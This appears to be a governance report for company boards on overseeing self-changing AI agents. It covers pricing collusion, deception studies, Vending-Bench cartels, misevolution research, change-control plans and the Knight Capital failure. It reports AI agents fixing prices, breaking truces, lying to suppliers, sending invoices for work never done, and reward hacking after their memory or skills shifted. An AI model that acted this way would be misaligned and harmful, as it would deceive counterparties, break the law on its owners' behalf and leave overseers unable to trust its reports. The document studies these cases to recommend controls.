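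These objections suggest that any given pricing program is unlikely to collude. But they don't account for the German margins, and they are weaker where competitors all buy from one supplier, because the competitors' systems may then be as alike as those in the laboratory. They also show that whether programs collude depends on engineers' choices, so a company can test for collusion. High prices alone don't prove collusion, however. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) warns against conflating the two, because collusion in the narrow sense requires several firms' behaviour to jointly keep prices high.

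### Training models to win customers

Sellers also compete through what they say about their products. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win sales, votes and engagement, then checked whether the models had become less honest.

For the sales test, a model wrote two pitches for an electronics product from its Amazon description. Another language model played twenty customers with different personalities, who commented on the pitches and chose one. The simpler of two training methods taught the pitch-writing model to reproduce only the winning pitch and the reasoning that had led to it. The second method also trained it to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou repeated the exercise with campaign statements based on candidates' biographies and with social media posts based on news articles. A separate model compared each message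 with its source and flagged misrepresentation or disinformation.

The results for the second method were:

| Test and model | Wins against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
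| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. It fell for Llama on social media, even though that model also became more engaging, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. El and Zou's own summary is harder to interpret because it pairs a 6.3% gain in sales from the first training method with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from the second. Its election figures also combine results from different models.

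Percentage increases also make the changes look larger than they are. Llama's 14.0% rise, for example, was from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches. Still, a retailer with a million product descriptions would have about 3,200 more misleading ones, and a sales report would show only the improvement. People also preferred the trained Llama's description in 520 of El and Zou's 925 paired comparisons, so the sales gain was not just a quirk of the simulation.

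The models made more false claims even though their instructions told them to stay truthful. The training rewarded whatever the audience chose and did not penalise false claims. A board that is told a system has been instructed to follow the law should therefore ask whether its training penalises versions that break the law.

### Agents told to maximise profit

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in business settings, has an agent run a simulated vending machine business for a simulated year in *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by e-mail, sets prices and deals with complaints. It is told that it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance". In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can write to each other.

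Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. In later games between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a model called Kimi K3, Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15, according to Inc. Russia. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the cut the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty for Opus. The management accepted complaints throughout but never acted on any of them.

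Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model at one point identified price-fixing as a possible breach of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, but later returned to similar schemes, such as dividing up the products. It also broke 11 truces with its rivals and refunded customers only $8.54 over the six games.

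The latest models behave differently, but not better in every way. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but still lied to suppliers. In one case it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results to a new supplier as its last distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

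High profits don't seem to require misconduct. GPT-6 Astra earned the most when running a machine alone, $15,515 on average, and never lied. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 in the same solo test, $9,235 against $11,182. Its refusal to collude can't explain the difference, because an agent running alone has no rival to collude with.

The agents knew they were in a simulation, and Andon Labs regards the results as observations that are too limited to rank models by trustworthiness. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson argues that the results still matter because people generally know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has yet shown that the models do.

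Tests with real money are few and small. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After e-mail providers blocked its mass mailings, an agent running the model Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done. The researchers voided the invoices, and no agent earned any revenue in 72 hours. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which also uses real businesses, all 15 ventures on display were losing money, between $18 and $503 each. Current agents may be poor at founding companies, but the invoices show that an unprofitable agent can still create legal trouble for its owner.

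Benchmarks of this kind have multiplied. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has agents negotiate with suppliers and judges them by their accumulated balance, and *AutoVend* (2026) notes that tests of AI sellers generally score the financial result. These scores don't show how an agent made its money. Andon Labs found the lies and cartels by reading the agents' e-mails and reasoning, and a company that picks a model by its financial score would miss them.

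### What the law covers

The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. The leading case on pricing software concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose product recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued it in 2024, alleging that the software used private data from competing landlords to align their rents. The two sides settled in November 2025. RealPage accepted a monitor for three years and limits on its use of non-public data (Reuters, *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing*, 2025). It paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Rico, Associated Press, 2025). A judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026).

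The law firm Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement* explains that the terms set separate limits for run time, when the software recommends a rent, and for training, when engineers build the model from past data. At run time, RealPage must stop using competitors' sensitive non-public information to determine rents. In training, it must stop using data from active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). A company that checks only the data its live pricing system uses would miss private data used to train the model months earlier.

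Opinions differ on how much the settlement changes. Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, from another law firm, tells landlords they can carry on mostly as before. LivCor, a landlord the government also sued, settled separately, and the Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026) likewise contains no admission. Because these defendants settled, no court decided whether they had broken the law, so other companies have no ruling to rely on.

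California and New York have since passed their own rules. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It bans using such an algorithm as part of an unlawful agreement, and coercing anyone to adopt the price it recommends. It also makes competition suits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to housing. It targets software that gathers rental data from several landlords and recommends rents or other terms to them, and it applies to landlords who use such software knowingly or recklessly. A separate New York statute requires many sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price.

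None of this clearly covers two companies whose programs, working separately and using public prices, both learn that undercutting the other is unprofitable. US courts have long held that charging similar prices is not illegal without an agreement. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, ruling that the licences did not themselves restrain trade. Customers could therefore pay cartel prices and have nobody to sue. The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed closing this gap by banning certain pricing algorithms outright, even where there is no agreement.

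The older law may again apply to companies that use language-model agents, because these agents can collude explicitly. The Arena agents e-mailed each other, proposed a minimum price and accepted it. If a company authorised an agent to negotiate for it and the agent sent such a message to a real competitor, the company would struggle to argue that there was no agreement. Courts have yet to settle the point, but the e-mails would be unusually clear evidence.

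### What a board can require

A company can put a legal limit into a system as a penalty or as a constraint. A penalty lowers the system's score when it does something forbidden. If the penalty for a forbidden price is $500 and charging that price earns an extra $600, the system will learn to charge it. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024) adds a penalty to the Q-learning update to discourage collusion, and finds that any such policy has to be adjusted to each market. A constraint blocks the action however much it would earn. Directors may not knowingly approve breaking the law for profit, so legal limits should be constraints.

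"Do not collude" is too vague for software to enforce. Lawyers and engineers have to translate it into limits that a program can check. Suppose a company runs 80 car parks and uses an agent to set the charges. The board could require three constraints:

- The agent and the people training it use only data sources that the legal department has approved, and none contains competitors' private information.
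- The agent cannot send messages to other car park operators. The e-mail system blocks them, so compliance doesn't depend on the agent following its instructions.
- The agent cannot publish a claim about a car park, such as "cheapest in the city centre", unless the claim matches a record that staff have checked.

These limits would not stop the agent from learning to keep prices high by watching its rivals' public signs, so the company also has to test outcomes. Before each release, engineers can run the new version in a simulated city against copies of itself and against different software, and calculate the collusion score. They can also force a simulated rival to cut its price and see whether the agent retaliates. Suppose the car parks would earn $2,000 a day under competition and $3,000 under a monopoly. If the approved version earned $2,100 in the simulation, it scored 0.1. If a retrained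 version earns $2,450, it scores 0.45, and the company holds it back until compliance staff understand the increase. Nobody knows the true competitive profit in a real city, so the score is better for flagging possible collusion than for proving it.

After release, the company can use the method of the German petrol study and compare margins at car parks with and without a competitor nearby. If margins rise only where a competitor uses similar software, lawyers should investigate. Staff should also check a sample of the agent's messages against its records, as Andon Labs did, because an agent that behaves well in a simulation may behave differently with real customers. Both checks have to continue as long as the agent keeps learning.

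Finally, a named compliance officer needs the power to halt the agent without asking the sales director, whose bonus may depend on the prices. Halting it should switch every car park to a fixed list of charges that staff have already approved. Without the list, a halt would close the car parks, and the officer would hesitate to halt the agent on a busy Saturday. The company should rehearse the switch at least once a year. The audit committee should receive a report of each real halt with the officer's reasons, and the agent should stay off until the officer agrees to restart it.

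## Agents that change themselves after approval

Even if a company tests its pricing agent before every release, an agent that keeps notes or writes its own tools also changes between releases, when nothing prompts anyone to test it again. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines how such changes affect safety. It defines "misevolution" as self-improvement that goes off course and leads to unintended or harmful results. Misevolution doesn't require an attacker, because an agent can draw the wrong lesson from ordinary work.

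Their experiments cover four routes of change: the model's weights and the agent's memory, tools and workflow.

### The misevolution experiments

The notes an agent writes for itself can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent running on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B work on a standard set of software problems for three rounds and write itself notes on strategy. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. Without the notes, it refused 99.4% of the requests and carried out one. With the notes, it refused 54.4% and carried out 33. Its weights had not changed, and it had written the notes while doing legitimate programming.

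In a second memory experiment, closer to office work, the researchers wrote 40 short histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each listed an agent's past actions and the feedback they had received, and was followed by a new request. The seven models never acted unsafely without a history, but did so in 71.8% of cases on average when given one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing a medical assistant, offered a user with a gunshot wound only reassurance and advice to breathe deeply. This is reward hacking without retraining, because the agent repeats whatever received good feedback before.

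The timing of the damage differed between routes. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the agent's behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly deteriorated. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn ratings. Changes to weights did damage gradually. In models that set themselves coding problems and learn from solving them, safety declined over 200 steps of training, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Another model, which learns to operate a computer by practising the tasks it fails, avoided phishing websites before this training but not afterwards. A quarterly test might therefore reveal a gradual decline, but an agent that learned a bad lesson just after one test could do damage for up to three months before the next.

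To test how agents make and reuse tools, the researchers gave them 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive of files, and the agent could write and save a tool for it. The second was similar but risky, such as unpacking an archive that might overwrite system files. Eight models handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Some failures came from faulty tools, and others from agents skipping a check when they used a sound one. Agents did even worse at judging other people's code. The researchers created 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of popular public projects, and the most cautious of six models refused only 7.28% of them.

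The workflow experiment used software that searches for the best arrangement of steps for a coding task. After 20 rounds, it settled on making three independent attempts and choosing among them. The innocuous-looking choosing step favoured detailed answers, which could be more harmful when the request was malicious.

Shao and colleagues tried simple repairs. They told the agent with memory to treat its memories as references, not rules, and gave the workflow's selection step an instruction to consider safety.

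| Route and measure | Before the change | After | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: malicious code requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: malicious code requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory: unsafe responses in office scenarios | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow: malicious code requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: malicious code requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

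All the repairs in the table helped, but none restored the original level of safety. Extra safety training for one of the self-trained models raised its rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training. A warning about outside code worked better, raising one model's refusal rate for malicious samples from 7.28% to 69.0%, although it still accepted nearly a third of them. For tools that agents write themselves, the researchers proposed a security scan before saving and a second check at each reuse, but they did not test either.

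### Later tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory repeated the memory and tool experiments on 11 newer models (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*). Some of its researchers also worked on the first study, so this isn't an independent replication. In customer service, ten of the 11 models acted unsafely in at least 90% of cases once they had a misleading history, compared with 10% or less without one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did so in any of the four fields. It was much less reliable with tools. It reused its own tools unsafely in 40% of cases and accepted 86% of the malicious projects, although most of the other models did worse on both tests. A good result on one route therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

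The sales results are harder to interpret. Ten models acted unsafely in 40% to 80% of sales cases even without a history, whereas Shao and colleagues had found no unsafe behaviour without memory. Each field also has only about ten cases, so a single case changes a score by about ten percentage points.

Adding an instruction to fix the problem had inconsistent results. The reminder about memories cut GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales from 100% to zero but left them at 100% in customer service. Two other models got worse in sales. A warning about outside code cut Gemini 3 Pro's acceptance of malicious projects from 95% to under 3%, but Kimi K2's only from 88% to 87%. A company that relies on such an instruction has to test it on its own model and tasks.

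Self-modification can also make an agent safer, depending on its experience. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues let agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrite the files that hold their core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried to trick them with 30 instructions hidden in web pages. All four resisted at least as well as before, and the worst performer's failure rate fell from 53% to 33%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to what the agents had been reading, since 34 of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook discussed safety.

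A separate group in Hong Kong and Adelaide studied skills, the saved procedures that an agent reuses on later jobs. Their paper, *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), describes a user who asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends local settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard. Much later, someone innocently asks for the standard scripts on a new computer, and the agent follows the saved skill and sends the files out.

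One study tested whether agents carry harm into later tasks through the skills they save. It ran 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence alternated malicious tasks with harmless ones, then ended with three harmless tasks after everything except the saved skills was wiped. The study covered 21 combinations of four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) and various methods of saving skills. Every combination saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the final tasks. Saving skills also improved performance on legitimate work in 15 combinations, so a manager comparing them by productivity alone would miss the problem.

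Mao and colleagues' repair is more encouraging than an extra instruction. Their software checks each skill when the agent saves it, and can delete or narrow an unsafe step but never add text. It also tracks the result each time an agent reuses a skill, and retires skills that keep causing harm. In tests on OpenClaw, harm in the final tasks fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, while performance on legitimate work during the learning phase changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points. The deletions removed some steps that later tasks needed. A gentler version kept more of those steps but reduced harm slightly less, by 16.0 points.

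### From the laboratory to a business

These experiments show that self-change can make an agent less safe, but they don't show how often this happens in companies, because none of them studied an agent that a business was using. Shao and colleagues wrote most of the misleading histories themselves, and Mao and colleagues planted malicious tasks. A real customer service history would be more mixed. The researchers also relied heavily on AI models to judge what was unsafe, although Mao and colleagues had people check a sample and found close agreement. All four agents that Mao and colleagues tested ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the results may differ for the models that companies usually use with those agents.

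Ordinary controls would also limit some of the damage. An agent that gives refunds to please customers can't do much harm if the payment system rejects any refund above $50. But the longest of these simulations of accumulating memory ran for 100 rounds, and a busy service agent could exceed that in a morning. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the field still needs larger tests in realistic settings, and that they did not study wasted resources or growing social bias.

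*MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for memory problems, compares a model's answers with and without its accumulated memory, and finds substantially fewer unsafe answers without it. A company's engineers could run a similar comparison by giving their agent the same 200 requests twice, once with its notes and once with an empty memory. If only the first run produces improper refunds, the notes are causing them.

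### Plans that approve changes in advance

US medical regulation already has rules for products that change after approval. Normally, a manufacturer that wants to make a significant change to a device must apply to the FDA again. Since December 2022, the law has allowed it to skip this step if the change follows a plan that the agency has already approved. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the three parts of such a plan should contain for AI software. The guidance isn't binding, but the law is. The current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts, according to the summary on its FDA page. The National Law Review dates this edition to 18 August 2025.

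The first part describes the planned modifications. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It asks how often the changes will happen, whether every device will get the same ones, and whether software or a person will implement them. The agency is willing to consider automatic changes, but it treats them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers set limits on them.

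The second part, the testing protocol, covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update, including what it will tell users. The manufacturer must set the pass mark before it sees the results. It must also keep the test data out of training, and should generally take that data from different hospitals or other sites.

The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests address those risks.

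A plan for software that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia could allow the manufacturer to retrain the software on new X-rays from the same kinds of patients, or to make it work with another brand of scanner. The plan could not allow the software to start recommending treatment, because that would be a new intended use. A change also falls outside the plan if the manufacturer didn't list it or didn't follow the testing protocol for it. In either case, a significant change will probably need a new application. Changing the plan itself generally needs one too. Departing from the plan can have legal consequences, including seizure of the product.

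Any company could write a plan like this for its own agent. Take a furniture retailer whose agent decides refund requests of up to $500, keeps notes on its work and writes its own tools. The retailer's plan might look like this:

| Change | Test before it takes effect | Who consents |
|---|---|---|
| A note about a product or courier | 300 past cases with known answers, some of them unreasonable requests | Nobody, if the agent passes |
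| A new or altered tool | A security scan and the same 300 cases | An engineer who does not run the agent |
| A new model from the supplier | All of the above, plus a week of deciding alongside the old model | The head of customer service |
| A higher refund limit, a new objective or a new use | Outside the plan | Whoever approved the agent in the first place |

The 300 cases should include easy ones. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that agents that adapted to complex airline tasks got worse at simple ones they had already mastered.

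The retailer should compare each new version with the one it originally approved as well as the previous one. If the plan tolerates a rise of 0.2 percentage points in the error rate per change, 35 changes could each pass and together take the rate from 5% to 12%. US law has a similar safeguard for medical devices. A manufacturer seeking clearance by showing that its new device resembles one already on the market must compare it with the version of the existing device that the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes under that device's plan.

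A manufacturer can't approve its own plan, but the retailer's managers could write theirs, run the tests and quietly loosen the pass mark in a bad month. The board can partly make up for this weakness by requiring a board committee to approve any change to the plan and by having internal audit repeat a sample of the tests.

### Gates, logs and rollback

Shao and colleagues end their study with a checklist for companies that deploy self-changing agents. It includes testing each change before it goes live, requiring human review of any attempt to alter the agent's basic goals or safety limits, keeping a log that nobody can alter, and having a tested way to return to an earlier version. They call these measures necessary but not sufficient.

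An approval gate for self-modification separates the agent that proposes a change from the software that applies it. The retailer's agent writes a proposed tool to a holding area and has no permission to write to the live system. Software tests the tool, and a named engineer then sees the old version, the new version, the test results and the experience that prompted the change. If she approves, the software installs the tool and records her decision. In the meantime, the agent keeps using its current version.

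The gate must check for consent in its own records and never rely on the agent's claim to have it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey of these risks, cites a set of tests on how false memories of authorisation can lead agents to take unauthorised actions. An agent that has noted "engineering approves tools of this kind" may act on that note even if it is long out of date or was never true.

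A log is useful only if the agent and the people who run it can add entries but cannot edit or delete them. One common technique gives each entry a code calculated from the entry before it, so altering an old entry makes the later codes wrong. A copy controlled by another department protects against deletion. For each change, the retailer would record the text before and after, the customer case that prompted it, the test results and the person who consented.

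The log also has to cover every place an agent can store what it learns. Liu and colleagues found that OpenClaw agents kept information from Moltbook in six forms, including new text files, program code, saved skills and their core instructions. A company that logged only the official memory file would have missed most of these.

Rollback means restoring an earlier version of the agent. In the refund simulation, a company that had saved a copy every ten rounds could have gone back to round 50, before the agent learned the bad lesson. It would also have had to remove the misleading rating from the agent's records, or the agent might have learned the same lesson again. Rollback would not have recovered the refunds already paid.

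*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), another survey, notes that controls that block a bad action usually do not change the memory or workflow that led to it, so the agent may try again. Restoring the memory alone may not be enough, because the agent could have written a tool based on a bad note. The retailer therefore needs to save and restore the model version, notes, tools and workflow together.

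An agent's tools deserve particular suspicion. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a ratchet in which a dangerous tool that proves useful stays in the agent's library through every later round, because self-improvement almost never selects for fewer abilities. It calls the ratchet irreversible, which goes too far for a company with working rollback. Mao and colleagues' software also shows that harmful skills can be retired, though someone has to do it. The retailer could give each tool an expiry date, after which the agent loses it unless an engineer renews it.

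### Why a board should see errors before correction

Boards usually hear about the errors that reach customers. Suppose the retailer's agent makes 10,000 refund decisions a month, and staff review each one before the customer sees it and catch 80% of the errors.

| | At approval | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the agent | 500 (5%) | 1,200 (12%) |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 400 | 960 |
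| Errors that reach customers | 100 (1%) | 240 (2.4%) |

The agent's own error rate has risen by seven percentage points, but the rate customers experience has risen by only 1.4. If the board has set a 3% limit on the rate customers experience, it will not be alerted.

Both rates have multiplied by 2.4, but they move together only while reviewers catch the same share of errors. If the retailer hires more reviewers and they catch 92% of the 1,200 errors, only 96 get through. The visible rate is then slightly lower than at approval, although the agent makes more than twice as many mistakes. If the reviewers are overworked and catch 60%, 480 errors get through and the visible rate doubles with no further change in the agent.

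The hidden deterioration matters even if customers never notice it. Staff now make 560 more corrections a month, which takes about 93 hours at ten minutes each. More seriously, a manager who sees a steady visible error rate of about 1% may conclude that the agent no longer needs reviewers. Removing them would expose customers to the full error rate of 12%.

Counting corrections doesn't give the true error rate, because it leaves out the errors that reviewers miss. In this example, corrections amount to 4% of decisions at first and 9.6% six months later. To estimate the missed errors, somebody outside the customer service team has to recheck a random sample of the decisions that reviewers passed. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 10 errors at the start and about 27 later. The board's report can then show the agent's error rate before review, the share of errors that reviewers catch, and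 the rate that reaches customers.

### When the job changes and the software does not

These controls all detect changes in the system, but a company can also change what it uses the system for without changing the software. Suppose the retailer's credit department finds the agent's notes on difficult customers and starts using them to decide who may pay in instalments. The agent now influences lending decisions that nobody approved it for. This triggers no approval gate, because the agent has learned nothing new and its error rate on refunds is steady.

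In *Board Oversight of AI*, a post on the University of Oxford's law faculty blog, Erpenbach proposes a "functional continuity review" to catch this kind of drift. The review checks whether a system still plays the same role, carries the same risk and shapes the same decisions as when the company approved it. She gives two examples of changes that can happen even when the paperwork is in order. In one, staff were meant to consult a tool but now just follow its output, so human sign-off becomes a formality. In the other, a company adopts a model to summarise documents and later uses it to rank or screen them, which brings different legal risks.

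Erpenbach wants boards to treat a significant model update, a change of supplier or a new connection to other software as a possible reason to reopen approval. At each review, directors would ask what the system now does and who relies on it, and record whether its role is still the one they approved. She would add these reviews to approval workflows and audit trails, which she considers central to responsible use.

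Her post is a short argument with no documented company case, and it does not define which updates count as significant. A supplier may update its model every few weeks, and a board that reopened approval each time would soon stop paying attention. The company can instead list in advance the changes that would reopen approval. For the retailer, these might be a new department using the agent's output, a new source of data, or a sharp fall in how often staff overrule the agent. If staff changed 4% of the agent's decisions at approval and now change 0.5%, the recheck of passed decisions would show whether the agent has improved or staff have stopped reading them.

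### The cost in speed

Managers may object that they chose a self-changing agent because it adapts quickly, and that it loses this advantage over ordinary software if every note has to wait for a committee. The objection has some merit, and heavy gates can also fail to ensure careful review. An engineer who must approve 200 notes a day and gives each one 30 seconds will spend 100 minutes on them and probably read few of them properly.

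But a gate delays only the agent's learning, not its daily work. The retailer's agent can keep answering customers at full speed with yesterday's notes while today's notes wait to be checked. A pre-approved change plan sets the tests beforehand so that most changes need no human review. The FDA's version is meant to let manufacturers update their products faster than they could with repeated applications. Cursor fits its automated tests into a cycle of about five hours. Mao and colleagues' results suggest that well-designed checks on saved skills reduce performance only slightly, at least in the laboratory.

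The objection is strongest where knowledge goes out of date quickly. In payment fraud, for example, criminals may change tactics within hours, so a bank that held back each update for a day could lose more to fraud than it saved by catching mistakes. It could instead release an update immediately to 2% of payments, restore the old version automatically if too many honest customers complain, and have a person review the change the next morning. The plan should name the kinds of change that may take this faster route. Management should report what it costs the company to delay all other changes, so that the board can decide whether each gate is worth keeping.

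## Trading firms and banks: named supervisors, limits and the power to stop

Approval gates control how a system may change. A company must also decide how much the system may do in normal operation, and who can stop it. Stockbrokers faced both questions early, because their software can commit the firm's money more than a thousand times a second. The best-known failure happened at Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares.

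### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange opened a new programme for small investors' orders. To take part, Knight had added code to SMARS, a program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to the exchanges. The official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a regulatory order from the SEC, the US stock market regulator. Knight accepted it without admitting or denying the findings.

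SMARS ran on eight servers. A technician copied the new code to seven of them but missed the eighth, which still held an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. When orders reached the eighth server that morning, Power Peg kept sending out smaller orders even after the customers' orders had been filled.

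Knight's faulty code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The firm was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails with the error message "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the software that sent orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

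Knight also had not told its technology staff when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. They searched for the fault while SMARS went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then started running Power Peg as well. Knight had not built an automatic stop for SMARS, although one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

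SMARS was ordinary automated software that did not learn, so Knight is not an example of a self-optimising system going wrong. The lesson about authority still applies, because a spending limit or an off switch works the same way whether the fault comes from a forgotten server or from something the system learned overnight. Both are more necessary for self-optimising systems, because Knight's engineers could not quickly diagnose a program that people had written, and they would have had less chance with one that had rewritten itself since the previous day.

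### Who answers for trading software

Knight had broken the SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010. The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to block orders before they reach it if they would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, have an obviously wrong price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Knight's monitoring screen measured positions only after the trades had happened, so it could not block these orders.

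The rule also requires the broker to review its controls at least once a year and its chief executive to certify that they comply, according to the SEC's guide to the rule. In March 2012, five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this wording was a drafting mistake, but the firm was not compliant, even though the eight senior employees who had signed supporting statements all thought it was.

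They were mistaken because the staff who carried out the reviews had listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when another of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices from leftover test data. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send out bad orders. A board that receives a signed certificate should therefore ask the signatory which failures they have seen the controls stop.

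Knight paid a $12 million penalty, which was small compared with its trading loss, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

European rules are more specific about the off switch. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires an investment firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. To cancel the right orders, a firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client sent them. Knight's staff could not quickly tell where the positions in their account had come from.

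Each year, the firm must also assess its trading systems and write a validation report. The assessment covers algorithms the firm bought as well as those it built, and the firm must test whether its systems and emergency controls can withstand stress. Internal audit, where the firm has one, checks the report, senior management approves it, and the firm must correct any deficiencies. Separate articles cover the controlled release of new algorithms and material changes to existing ones.

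However, cancelling orders does not undo trades, so a kill function would not have reversed those Knight had already made. An effective stop also has to block new orders, because a program that can still send them can replace the cancelled ones within seconds.

Britain's conduct regulator, the FCA, has a version of the same standard in its handbook, and British law also makes named people accountable. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and reached most other financial firms in 2019, a firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management role. It must also write down what that person is responsible for. The regulator can take action against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the firm from breaking a rule in their area. People who approve or monitor trading algorithms fall into a lower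 tier, whom the firm itself must certify as fit for the job.

Under the American certificate, one person answers for every control in the firm, including many that he or she has never seen. The British system divides responsibility into areas that a manager can plausibly understand, which makes it harder for managers to blame one another. Neither system gives the named person a working way to stop trading. Even with a perfect statement of responsibilities, a manager at Knight would still have been watching a delayed screen that showed no limit.

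### What regulators ask of banks that rely on models

Banks have related rules for model risk, the risk of loss from relying on a model's output. For example, a model that estimates which borrowers will default can be wrong, or a manager can use it for loans it was not built to assess.

Guidance from 2011 made a US bank's board and senior management responsible for a bank-wide approach to model risk. On 17 April 2026 three regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Its governance section gives the board no task of its own. It recommends that a bank identify who is responsible for each stage of a model's life, and that models face "effective challenge" from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get a model changed.

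The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose its own controls for them. The agencies plan to ask the industry for information about these systems, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

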